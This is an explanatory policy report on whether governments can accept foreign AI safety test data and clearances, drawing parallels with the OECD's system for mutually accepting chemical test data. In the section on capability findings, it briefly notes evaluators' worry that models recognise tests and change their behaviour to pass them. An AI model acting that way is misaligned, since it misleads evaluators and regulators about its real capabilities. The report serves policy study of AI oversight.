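# Accepting Foreign AI Test Data and Accepting Foreign Judgements That a Model Is Safe Enough

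## The steps between a test result and a safety decision

Several governments now test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Realistic tests are slow and costly, few organisations can run them well, and developers tend to release the same model in many countries. Governments therefore have to decide how much of another country's safety assessment to accept, as regulators of chemicals, medicines and aircraft did long ago.

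Suppose country A tests a new model for hacking ability, judges it safe enough and lets the developer release it. The developer then wants to offer the same model in country B. B's regulator (the receiving regulator) could run all the tests again, draw its own conclusions from A's test records, or treat A's clearance as settling the matter. The choice is complicated because A's result covers five steps. A recorded what the model did in the test (the test data), used those records to state what the model can do (the capability finding), estimated how much harm that would lead to (the risk estimate), judged that this much harm was acceptable (the risk conclusion), and used its legal powers to allow the release (the regulatory decision). The receiving regulator can accept A's work up to any of these steps and do the rest itself.

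B may not even be able to test again. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. The institute did publish results on two OpenAI models that December, so by then it again had access to models from at least one of the companies. A country with a smaller testing programme could presumably count on less access.

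### What a dangerous-capability test is, and who runs it

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that someone could misuse to cause harm and records how far the model gets. The simplest kind is a set of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one called DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with US government testers. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which generally got about half the questions right. The best model got about 67% right.

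Other tests give the model tools and let it act, for instance by trying to break into a mock computer network called a cyber range. Testers can also measure "uplift", which is how much better a novice does at a task with the model's help than without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests with representative numbers of human participants are still uncommon.

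Developers run such tests on their own models. One company promises regular "early warning evaluations" in its safety framework, which is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These raise an alert when a model may soon become capable enough that it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The paper gives the company half marks for risk monitoring, on the grounds that it should also track indicators of risk other than capability.

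Outside evaluators, many of them nonprofits, also test models, usually on terms that the developer sets. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release, but the group got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Outside testing also has little legal backing. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them under specified conditions.

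The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the federal standards agency NIST. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the US centre has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed the British and American model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House has since finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities. Unlike these two bodies, the EU AI Office has legal powers over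 the companies whose models it examines, because it is the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI studies what models can do but does not license them, so a country that wanted to adopt a British clearance of a model might find that Britain had never issued one.

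### One result, followed from the test to the permit

In a hypothetical test, Country A's institute puts a model on a mock company network and gives it ten attempts to take control of the network. The model gets no human help, and each attempt has a fixed computing budget. The institute turns off the model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that would limit harm in normal use. The model succeeds in seven of the ten attempts.

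**Test data.** These are the seven successes and three failures, the logs of each run, and the test conditions (the network, tools, number of attempts and budget). The conditions are part of the data because seven in ten is the model's score in this set-up and means little without them. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a test may allow less of these than later users will have. Small changes in prompting can also change the score.

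**Capability finding.** A's institute writes: "The model can take over a small company network without human help." This involves interpretation, because the sentence covers small company networks in general and the institute tried only one. Someone also had to decide whether the three failures happened because the model lacked the ability or just because the budget ran out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results are informative outside the specific test setting. Evaluators also worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

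A regulator can accept foreign test data without accepting the conclusion drawn from it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a range with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI concluded that the two newer models could compromise a more secure network without human help. But a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. A foreign regulator could accept all 23 successful runs as sound and still conclude only that the models can take over such a network once they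 can reach its internal systems.

**Risk estimate.** Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability tests alone cannot express risk, which combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. One method they describe starts from a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking mid-sized companies. The analyst splits the attack into steps and finds out how often it succeeds without AI. The analyst then uses test scores as a rough proxy for how much the model changes each step, and combines the results into an overall figure. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) describes a similar approach among evaluators in Europe, who start with historical data on a threat, measure how much AI adds to a bad actor's abilities, and then consider whether the addition creates a risk to society as a whole.

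This step adds assumptions about users, safeguards and surroundings. In the invented case, A assumes that criminals can reach the model only through the developer's monitored service, that filters stop most hacking requests, and that most companies in A have staff watching their networks. On those assumptions, it expects the model to cause two additional serious break-ins a year in A. None of the assumptions comes from the ten runs, and the one about companies might be false in B.

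The caveats on the Zero Energy test show why this step is hard to do well. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the mock network had automated protection but no security team responding to the attack, and one of the Windows defences was off for technical reasons. Those conditions make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-staffed company. However, better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said the mock network may be more secure than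 many real ones and urged organisations to strengthen their defences now.

The form of an estimate also affects how easily B can use it. The EU's code of practice allows a probability distribution, but also a verbal score such as "moderate". B can use an estimate like "two more break-ins a year" as it stands, but would first have to find out what A means by "moderate".

**Risk conclusion.** A now judges whether two additional serious break-ins a year are acceptable. If it had decided beforehand to tolerate up to five from a model this useful, the risk is acceptable. That limit is a value judgement, and more testing could not show whether five was the right number. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the US regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which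 a policy requires extra safeguards or forbids release. With such a threshold, the capability finding directly determines the consequence. Whoever set the threshold made a risk estimate and a value judgement, at least implicitly, but a foreign reader may not be able to see either.

**Regulatory decision.** A's regulator permits the release on condition that the developer keeps its monitoring on and reports incidents. This step requires legal authority, and B's regulator may lack the power to impose the same conditions or to block a release at all. If the developer offers the model in B without the monitoring, A's conclusion no longer applies, because A estimated the risk with monitoring in place.

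### Where the receiving regulator can stop

Set out this way, the options open to B are easy to list.

| The last thing B accepts from A | What B still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Run its own test and everything after it |
| Test data: seven successes in ten, with logs and conditions | Decide what the runs show about the model |
| Capability finding: the model can take over a small company network | Estimate the harm, given B's own users, safeguards and defences |
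| Risk estimate: two more serious break-ins a year | Check that the estimate holds in B, then judge whether B can accept it |
| Risk conclusion: the risk is acceptable | Issue a decision under B's law |
| Regulatory decision: the permit | Nothing, if B's law already gives A's permits effect |

Three terms describe parts of this table. **Data acceptance** means that B uses A's test data in its own assessment without requiring anyone to repeat the test. B may still interpret the test runs differently from A or ask for further tests. The OECD's system for chemicals requires only data acceptance from its members.

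**Reliance** means that B gives weight to A's assessment but makes its own decision about whether the risk is acceptable, and remains responsible for that decision. B might use only A's capability finding, use A's risk estimate after adjusting it, or treat A's risk conclusion as the opinion of a competent colleague.

**Deference** means B adopts A's risk conclusion instead of reaching its own. B's regulator may still sign a permit, but nobody in B has judged whether the risk is acceptable there.

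In practice, reliance can be hard to distinguish from deference. A regulator that skims each foreign report and always agrees keeps formal responsibility but exercises little judgement of its own. A fair way to tell the two apart is to ask whether B's lower tolerance for risk would ever lead it to refuse a model that A had cleared on the same evidence.

Existing cooperation seems to fall mostly in the upper half of the table. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). As its title indicates, it assesses what the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can do. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), an Oxford paper, sets out options for how closely the two bodies might work together on risk thresholds, ranging from joint research, through aligned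 methods and shared methods, to thresholds that each side tailors for itself. Under aligned methods, the two sides would recognise each other's measurements of risk, which does not go as far as adopting each other's conclusions. The case for cooperating at this level is practical. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised tests could cut companies' costs even where the tests serve different regulatory approaches.

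When country A judges a model acceptable, it does so by its own standard, so if country B tolerates less risk, adopting A's conclusion means adopting A's tolerance too. But B might know that A is the stricter of the two, or that a particular model falls so far below both countries' limits that the gap between them doesn't matter. Some medicines and aviation regulators do adopt foreign conclusions, though their countries are unlikely to agree about every risk. It is therefore unclear whether disagreement about capability thresholds and risk tolerances rules out deference or only makes it harder.

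## How countries accept each other's chemical test data

Chemicals regulators have faced country B's choice for decades. A company with a new pesticide usually wants to sell it in many countries, and each country's regulator wants to know whether the substance harms people, kills fish or lingers in soil. If every regulator insisted on its own tests, companies would pay for the same experiments several times and laboratories would use far more animals. In 1981, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them industrialised countries, agreed to accept each other's test data, but each country still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough. This system is called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD).

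### What the 1981 Decision makes binding

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) says that member countries must accept data from chemical tests done in another member country if the tests followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). They must accept the data "for purposes of assessment" and for other uses that protect people and the environment. The Test Guidelines are agreed methods for particular tests. GLP is a set of quality rules for how a laboratory plans, runs, records and reports a study.

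That duty is in Part I of the text, which is legally binding. Part II only recommends that members use the Guidelines and GLP in their own testing. According to the OECD's page on these acts, a Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation has no legal force, though the organisation expects members to do their utmost to follow it. So a country can let its laboratories test chemicals by some other method, but other countries then have no duty to accept the results.

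Part I gives countries a reason to do what Part II recommends. CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, told the OECD about a country that proposed its own toxicology guidelines for pesticides but then realised it had to use the OECD's. Part II did not require this, but the country would still have had to accept foreign studies that followed the OECD's guidelines, so foreign companies would have had little need to follow a separate national method. Most countries now copy the Guidelines and GLP into their regulations word for word or with minor changes, according to an OECD case study of the system.

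The phrase "for purposes of assessment" limits the duty to accepting data. The OECD's background note to the Decision describes the principle as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", and adds that how the receiving country interprets the results "is its own prerogative". If a study finds enlarged livers in rats at a certain dose, B must accept that finding, but B decides whether the enlargement counts as harm and what it implies for farm workers.

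The OECD (2015) explains that once a country has received a qualifying study, it cannot ask anyone to repeat it. The country can still decide that the chemical is too risky and keep the product off its market. It can also require more tests if it needs more information to decide or if the results make the evidence less clear. It may also use studies that don't follow an OECD method, such as older studies or ones that use a new technique, if it considers them scientifically valid.

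Each country also sets its own data requirements, which are the lists of studies a company must submit before a regulator will consider its product. These are easy to confuse with the Test Guidelines. A Guideline specifies how to run an inhalation test, for example, but each country decides whether to require one. If B requires the test and A does not, MAD does not exempt the company from commissioning it for B. If a company sends B an inhalation study that B does not require, B decides how to use it, if at all.

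The right to ask for more tests may be a weak point, because a regulator that distrusted a foreign study could request a slightly different one and call it additional information. The system seems to rely mostly on complaints and peer pressure to prevent this. The OECD encourages companies to report any country that rejects a MAD study, and gives them a password-protected site where they can describe differences in how countries apply GLP. A working party of officials then reviews the comments and suggests what to do.

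### Methods, laboratory rules and inspectors

Requiring countries to accept data from laboratories they have never visited would be reckless without some assurance about those laboratories. The OECD's members built up that assurance in stages over about sixteen years.

The Test Guidelines, a collection of over 160 methods, are the base of the system. They cover a chemical's physical properties, its effects on health and the environment, how it breaks down or accumulates, and the residues that pesticides leave. Because countries share these methods, a regulator abroad knows how the laboratory should have run the test. The collection changes almost every year. In October 2012, for example, the Council added two guidelines, updated seven and deleted seven. Since 2018 the OECD's chemicals committee has been able to make such changes without going back to the Council, because they are purely technical.

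In the 1970s, some governments discovered that testing laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies, according to the OECD's questions and answers. In response, experts from member countries drafted the GLP Principles at the end of that decade, and the OECD Council adopted a revised version in 1997. The Principles apply to laboratory, greenhouse and field studies, but not to studies on human subjects. They cover routine matters such as laying out storage areas to prevent contamination and calibrating equipment, according to the OECD's page on chemical testing.

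Each study has a study director, one named person responsible for all of it. Quality assurance staff, who take no part in the study, check that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory must also archive its raw data, the original records of what people and instruments observed, so that an inspector can trace a figure in the report to its source long afterwards.

GLP covers the process a laboratory follows, not the scientific merit of the experiment, so a laboratory could comply fully while running a test that answers the wrong question. The Test Guidelines are meant to prevent this.

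After the events of the 1970s, a laboratory's own claim to follow GLP would not have been enough to reassure people. The OECD Council's *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989) therefore requires countries that test chemicals under GLP to set up national monitoring. In each country, a monitoring authority inspects laboratories and audits studies. To audit a study, inspectors compare the raw data with the report, check that the laboratory followed its plan, and look for anything in the methods that could have undermined the results. Inspectors must have no financial or other interest in the laboratory, the study or the companies paying for it.

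The 1989 Act also obliges each country to recognise another's assurance that data came from work done under GLP, provided the other country meets its own obligations under the Act. B's inspectors therefore don't have to fly to A. A must have a procedure for giving B information about any laboratory or study that B has good reason to doubt. According to a Government of Canada document on GLP, the Act also narrowed the original promise, so that countries only have to accept data from countries that have set up a monitoring authority.

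Someone then has to check the inspectors, and the OECD's members do this to each other. About every ten years a team of two or three people from other countries' monitoring programmes visits each national programme. They go through its paperwork and watch a full laboratory inspection from start to finish, including the audits of studies. A working group of officials from all the monitoring authorities reviews the team's report and decides whether the programme complies. Ten years is a long gap, and a programme could deteriorate a good deal between visits, though other countries can raise doubts about individual laboratories in the meantime. (An AI version of the system would need some counterpart to both the guidelines and the inspections.)

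The Council's third act, from 1997, opened MAD to countries outside the OECD. A new country begins as a provisional adherent. It must accept qualifying data from the other participating countries, but they don't have to accept its data because no one has evaluated its inspectors yet. Meanwhile, it builds its monitoring programme, sends people to training courses and observes evaluations in other countries. If its programme then passes an evaluation, the country becomes a full adherent with the same rights and duties as an OECD member. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have all become full adherents.

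Countries belong to the system individually. When the United Kingdom was about to leave the European Union, a British inspector wrote a post for the UK medicines regulator, *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (MHRA, 2019), assuring laboratories that regulators in Europe and elsewhere would keep accepting their data. Britain had signed up at national level, so leaving the EU made no difference.

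### When a country must accept a study

The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) gives three conditions, all of which a study must meet before other countries have to accept it:

- The laboratory followed OECD Test Guidelines and GLP.
- A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
- That programme has passed an OECD evaluation.

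The laboratory must also be in an OECD member or a full adherent, and its own country's inspectors must have found that it complies with GLP. An OECD member's data gain their privileged status from the day the working group concludes that the country complies. A non-member's data gain it from the day the country signs a letter to the OECD's Secretary-General committing itself to MAD.

| The study | Must B accept it? |
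|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions, and the laboratory completed it on or after its country's qualifying date | Yes |
| The laboratory completed it before that date, even if the OECD's evaluators had already made a successful visit | No |
| Comes from a provisional adherent or a country outside the system | No |
| Comes from a country outside the system, but inspectors from a MAD country have approved the laboratory | No |
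| Concerns a pesticide, and the country's programme monitors only industrial chemicals | No |
| Comes from a laboratory that its national authority has never inspected | No |
| Comes from an inspected laboratory, but the study director does not claim compliance with GLP | No |

If the answer is no, B may still accept the study. The guidance treats acceptance as voluntary in cases before the qualifying date, and suggests that B's regulator consult its own monitoring authority if necessary.

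The rules about product types are stricter for a country's exports of data than for its imports. If a full adherent's inspectors cover only industrial chemicals, other countries don't have to accept its pesticide studies. But according to the OECD's questions and answers, even a provisional adherent with such a limited programme must accept data on every type of product from the countries that qualify. This makes sense if monitoring is meant to vouch for a country's own laboratories, since a country doesn't need inspectors to read a study done elsewhere.

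### One study, from the laboratory to the foreign regulator

Suppose a company has developed a new pesticide ingredient and pays a laboratory in country A to test whether repeated doses harm rats. The company wants to sell the product in country B.

The study formally begins when the study director signs a plan that sets out the aims and the design. During the study, the laboratory's quality assurance staff inspect the work and report to the study director and management. At the end, the study director signs the final report, which includes a statement of how far the study complied with GLP. If part of the work took place at another site, the statement must cover that site too. The quality assurance staff add a signed statement in which they list their inspections and confirm that the report reflects the raw data.

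A's monitoring authority may never look at this particular study. Most authorities carry out a full inspection of each laboratory every two to three years and audit some of its studies during the inspection. In some countries, inspectors come only when something prompts them, such as the national regulator receiving the laboratory's data. The authority records the inspection result in an annual overview on a password-protected OECD website that foreign regulators can consult.

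The company now sends the report to B's pesticide regulator. The OECD's guidance recommends that the regulator look up the laboratory before assessing the study. The laboratory's name and address should match those in the report. Its last inspection should have included study audits, because an inspection of the premises alone doesn't confirm anything about the studies done there. The inspection should also have covered toxicity testing, the kind of work in this report. Most monitoring authorities accept an inspection that took place up to three years after the study ended, although some regulators require the laboratory to have passed one before the work began.

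B's next step depends on the laboratory's status in the overview. If it is "in compliance", the regulator can go on to the report. If it is "pending", the regulator should ask for an explanation, and some monitoring authorities advise against accepting the laboratory's GLP claims in the meantime. If it is "not in compliance", B cannot treat the study as GLP work or use it for regulatory purposes. An earlier pass doesn't change this if the laboratory completed the study after that pass and then failed its next inspection.

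If the laboratory is in order, B's regulator checks the report for completeness. It looks for the purity and stability of the substance, a full account of methods and results, any departures from the plan, and the two signed statements. It also checks the wording of the GLP claim, and should be suspicious of a study "conducted in the spirit of GLP". It should also be suspicious of results that vary more than expected or conflict with other scientific sources. If the report doesn't properly identify the substance that the rats received, the regulator should refuse the GLP claim and may reject the data.

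Many problems are less clear-cut, such as a changed address or a gap in the inspection record. B's regulator then asks B's monitoring authority, which contacts its counterpart in A. The counterpart may supply the missing information. Otherwise, B can request an audit of the study, even if the laboratory is in good standing. Inspectors from A carry out the audit after the two sides agree how thorough it should be. If the inspectors find serious failures, B refuses the GLP claim and can reject the data.

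So B does accept one foreign judgement when it relies on A's inspectors to say whether the laboratory follows the rules. But that judgement concerns record-keeping and procedure, B can challenge it, and inspectors from other countries have watched A's inspection authority at work. There are no comparable checks on A's view of whether the pesticide is safe enough.

Once the study has passed these checks, B's toxicologists begin the scientific evaluation. The guidance is deliberately limited to a study's GLP status and doesn't cover how to interpret the results or assess the risk. B's regulator remains responsible for both.

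### What the system saves

The OECD, which runs MAD, has published the most detailed estimate of its benefits. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) put the net saving to governments and industry at more than €309 million a year. The figure covers the OECD's whole chemical safety programme, which also includes common formats for paperwork and software that predicts a chemical's properties, but most of the savings come from tests that companies don't have to repeat. Of the roughly €318 million in gross savings, pesticide tests account for €207 million, tests of biocides (such as disinfectants) for €61 million, and tests of new industrial chemicals for most of the rest.

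To get these numbers the OECD had to imagine a world without MAD. It assumed that each country or region would have developed slightly different test methods and laboratory rules, and that regulators would have refused some foreign data as a result. It put the refused share at 30% for industrial chemicals and 35% for pesticides and biocides. For pesticides the calculation then goes as follows. About 11 new ingredients a year come onto the market, each in an average of 3.5 world regions, and testing one ingredient costs about €21.5 million. With MAD, companies test each ingredient once:

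11 × €21.5 million = €236.5 million

Without MAD, they would also have to repeat 35% of the testing for each of the other 2.5 regions:

2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million = €206.9 million

That second sum is the saving. It is proportional to the 35%, which comes from industry surveys. The companies surveyed were guessing how regulators would behave without MAD, which began in 1981, and they benefit from MAD. The €21.5 million is also the pesticide makers' own figure. The OECD considers the refusal rates conservative, since it doubts that countries would accept 65–70% of data from methods different from their own. It may well be right, but without MAD, companies might have learned to design one study that satisfied several regulators, or governments might have made bilateral deals. If the refusal rates were half what the OECD assumed, its formulas would give a net saving of about €156 million, which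 is still many times what the programme costs.

The OECD also left out some costs. It deducted about €8.4 million a year for its own staff and for national delegates' time and travel, but not what governments spend on inspecting laboratories or what laboratories spend on complying with GLP. In the hypothetical case the OECD used for comparison, though, countries would have had their own laboratory rules, so much of that money would have been spent anyway.

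The estimate also leaves out some benefits. Drug companies run many of the same tests, but the estimate excludes medicines because the companies' survey answers were inconsistent. It also excludes the sales that companies would lose while waiting for repeat tests. Industry sources told the OECD that these sales could be worth about as much as the avoided testing, since a delayed pesticide can miss a whole growing season. Overall, the evidence better supports a saving in the hundreds of millions of euros a year than the exact figure of €309 million.

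Laboratories also use fewer animals. For new industrial chemicals alone, the OECD estimated that its programme cuts the number from about 58,000 a year to about 25,300, a reduction of 32,702. It credits 22,801 of these to MAD and 9,901 to predictions from computer models or from similar chemicals, which can replace a test. The split is rough because the OECD divided the total in proportion to the animals used and avoided per chemical. The total also depends on the same 30% refusal rate. Pesticides and biocides need much more testing, and the OECD expects the programme to spare even more animals there, but it did not calculate how many.

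MAD reduces regulators' workload much less. Reviewing the full set of studies on a new pesticide ingredient and writing a report takes a government about 1.95 person-years, which the OECD values at €168,480. Producing those studies costs the company nearly 130 times as much. MAD spares the company most of the cost of repeating the studies for another country, but that country's regulator still has to review them and reach its own decision.

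A government can avoid some of this work if another government has already reviewed the pesticide and written its report in the OECD's standard format. Officials estimate that using such a report saves 1.02 of the 1.95 person-years a review takes. Across all new pesticides, this comes to about €2.2 million a year, less than 1% of the gross savings. The amount is small because reviewing costs much less than testing, and about half of the review work remains even with a good foreign report.

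Some companies would like governments to go further. A representative of a biocide maker complained to the OECD that sending a standard set of six short-term toxicity tests to 30 member countries leads to 180 reviews, 174 of them redundant. Those 174 reviews are redundant if all 30 regulators would have interpreted the studies the same way, but MAD allows them to interpret the studies differently. OECD countries later tried to share assessments and even decisions, but each country still made its own decisions.

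## Why chemical risk decisions stayed national

In many countries a company has to notify the government before it makes or imports a new industrial chemical, such as a paint additive. The notification describes the substance, its intended uses and its test results. Even with MAD, the company has to submit a notification in each country, and each government does its own assessment. In 1998 OECD countries began to discuss whether they could share more of that work, an aim they called Mutual Acceptance of Notifications (MAN). In its fullest form, one country would accept another's decision that a chemical was safe enough.

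### The plan to accept each other's decisions

The OECD set up a task force on new chemicals in 1999. By 2004 its members were 16 countries, the European Commission and industry representatives. A group of its experts drafted a vision for MAN in 2003, and *Finding Common Ground* (Environment Canada and Health Canada, 2004) explains it. The experts imagined a world where "countries can see and accept each others' decisions" and a company could sell everywhere after filing one notification.

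Under the proposal, one country would defer to another's decision only when the two seemed to face the same risk. They would first agree on the chemical's hazard, meaning the harm it can do and the dose at which it does it. Country B would then compare the company's plans for B with the plans that country A had already assessed. If the uses and volumes were both the same, B would accept A's decision. If either differed, B would do its own risk assessment.

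The saving in staff time appealed to governments. Environment Canada and Health Canada hoped to use other countries' decisions on simpler chemicals and spend more of their own effort on the difficult ones. But the same strategy committed Canada to keeping its "sovereign right" to decide which new chemicals could enter the country. Canada could have kept the legal power to refuse a chemical and agreed not to use it when the uses and volumes matched, but that agreement would have left the power with little practical effect. Companies, at least, could have chosen whether to use MAN, since the experts planned to run it alongside the ordinary national procedures.

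Some countries had already taken small steps towards accepting foreign assessments. Australian law allowed the regulator to accept assessment reports from selected countries, including Canada. Canada and the United States had shared assessments since a pilot programme in 1996.

### How the Parallel Process worked

The OECD's members started with a much more modest arrangement, the Parallel Process. They agreed on a two-year pilot in November 2004, began it in 2005, settled its detailed procedure in February 2006 and later extended the pilot by a year. The OECD then published standing procedures for the process (OECD 2012).

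Suppose a company wants to sell a new paint additive in countries A, B and C. It asks A to be the lead country, and asks B and C, where it will file its notifications later, to take part as secondary countries. Other countries can join as observers, which see the information and comment informally. Every participating government signs a letter for that one chemical. The letters include an agreement on disclosure, because governments could not otherwise share the company's confidential information.

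The company next proposes a set of information that should satisfy all three countries. As OECD (2006) explained for the pilot, the set covers the chemical's physical properties, how it breaks down or builds up in the environment, and its effects on wildlife and people. The company doesn't have to test for everything, and can instead offer results for a closely related chemical or predictions from a computer model if it explains why they are good enough. A chairs a meeting where the governments and the company review the proposal. This addresses the differences between national lists of required studies, which MAD does not resolve. The pilot did not require complete agreement on the set, and A could record any remaining differences between countries.

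Once the list is final, the company files its notification in A and sends B and C the studies, or summaries of them. A's regulator drafts a hazard assessment, or reviews one that the company has written, and sends the draft to B and C for comment. B might argue that A has underrated the kidney damage in a rat study. A considers the comments and revises the draft, but its legal deadline keeps running. Under the pilot's rules, A went ahead with its decision if B's comments came too late.

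The company can then file in B and C with the finished hazard assessment. B and C use that assessment in their own risk assessments and decide under their own laws. A can also send them any risk assessment it has written, which they may consider or ignore.

The company's paperwork shrank less than promised in the 2003 vision. Companies still had to file Japan's usual form, in Japanese, according to *OECD における Mutual Acceptance of Notifications（MAN）の実現に向けたパラレル・プロセス パイロット・フェーズへの化審法の対応について*, a notice on the pilot from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the economy ministry (METI) and the Ministry of the Environment. The shared hazard assessment and the papers for foreign regulators were in English.

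The Parallel Process goes further than MAD because the governments try to agree on how to interpret the studies, but it is also much weaker because it creates no duty to accept anything. Any government or the company can leave at any stage, and a government that stays is "not obliged to agree" with the lead country's hazard assessment.

It is hard to tell how much companies used the process. The *International Activities Inventory* of Canada's New Substances Program listed questionnaires that would collect lessons from companies and governments. The OECD's 2012 summary reported that both sides had benefited from the pilot, but it did not state how many chemicals had gone through the process or estimate how much time it had saved.

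### Why hazard assessments travel further than risk assessments

Countries can share a hazard assessment because it mostly concerns the substance itself. If a given dose damages a rat's kidneys in A, the same dose will damage a rat's kidneys in B. Risk also depends on exposure, which is how much of the chemical reaches people or wildlife, how often, and by what route. Exposure can differ a great deal between countries. (A hazard assessment resembles a capability finding for an AI model, though exposure to an online model may vary less from country to country.)

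An invented case shows how much difference exposure can make. Suppose A and B agree that the paint additive harms fish at average concentrations above 10 micrograms per litre. A factory in A releases 100 kg a year into a river that carries a billion cubic metres of water a year:

100 kg ÷ 1,000,000,000 m³ = 0.1 micrograms per litre

That is a hundredth of the harmful level. A factory in B makes the same amount of the same product and also releases 100 kg a year, but into a stream that carries only 5 million cubic metres:

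100 kg ÷ 5,000,000 m³ = 20 micrograms per litre

That is twice the harmful level. A can reasonably allow the additive and B can reasonably refuse it, with no disagreement about the science.

The 2003 plan would also have failed in this case. Because the use and the volume are the same in both countries, B would have accepted A's decision and lost its fish. A safer rule would also have compared rivers, sewage treatment, workplace ventilation and consumer habits, but collecting all that would have required B to do much of the work of a risk assessment.

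Hazard assessments also involve judgement. Toxicologists can disagree about whether an effect in rats matters for people, or how large a safety margin to leave. They are disagreeing about the same substance, though, so they can try to settle it by looking at the studies together. But country B cannot learn from country A's studies how much water flows past B's factories.

### Why the wider aim lapsed

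The fullest explanation comes from Doa and Schweer's account of the task force, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. Doa probably knows the subject well, because she used to lead chemical safety reviews at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to a Wall Street Journal report on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's website, *Republicans Want to Make It Easier for Companies to Use New Chemicals*. But she and Schweer had a reason to stress the failure, because they were arguing against a bill that would give foreign approvals more weight.

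By one account, OECD members considered whether one country could automatically adopt another's decision on a new chemical, concluded that it could not, and "walked away from the idea". Countries had different laws and safety standards, which led to different data requirements, reviews and restrictions. Exposure also differed between countries, and confidentiality rules limited what governments could show each other.

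Official records support part of this. From the start, the pilot left decisions to each country. OECD rules from 2006 preserved each country's right to make its own risk-based decisions, and when the Government of Canada invited companies to take part, it told them that each country would use the shared hazard assessment to make its own decision. In 2018 the OECD adopted its *Decision-Recommendation on the Co-operative Investigation and Risk Reduction of Chemicals*. One of its two parts concerns common methods for assessing hazard and exposure, which is consistent with the OECD having settled for sharing methods.

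The records are less clear about whether the members ever formally gave up on MAN. In 2012 the OECD still described shared hazard assessments as the "first step" towards it. The members may have dropped the aim later, or it may have faded because nobody took further steps. The specific reasons Doa and Schweer give are plausible, and the experts of 2003 had already seen that exposure was a problem, but Doa and Schweer's account remains the main evidence for what the members concluded.

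They also mention a more mundane cause, which may have mattered more than they suggest. EU countries left the task force after the EU adopted REACH, its general law on chemicals, because REACH has no separate notification for new chemicals. Ten of the 16 countries on the task force in 2004 belonged to the EU. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States carried on, but without the European market the scheme had much less to offer companies, whatever its members thought about exposure.

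### Atrazine, and a difference that exposure does not explain

Atrazine is a weedkiller that maize farmers have used since the late 1950s. The Parallel Process was for new industrial chemicals, so atrazine, an old pesticide, was never a candidate for it. But regulators in the EU and the United States both studied atrazine at length, using much of the same toxicology, and reached opposite decisions. The EPA decided in 2003 that farmers could keep using it under certain conditions, including extra monitoring of water supplies. The European Commission refused to approve it in 2004.

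The American legal limit for drinking water is 3 micrograms per litre, as an annual average. The EU limit is 0.1, which is thirty times lower. A water supply that averages 1 microgram per litre is well within the limit in Iowa but contains ten times the amount allowed in France.

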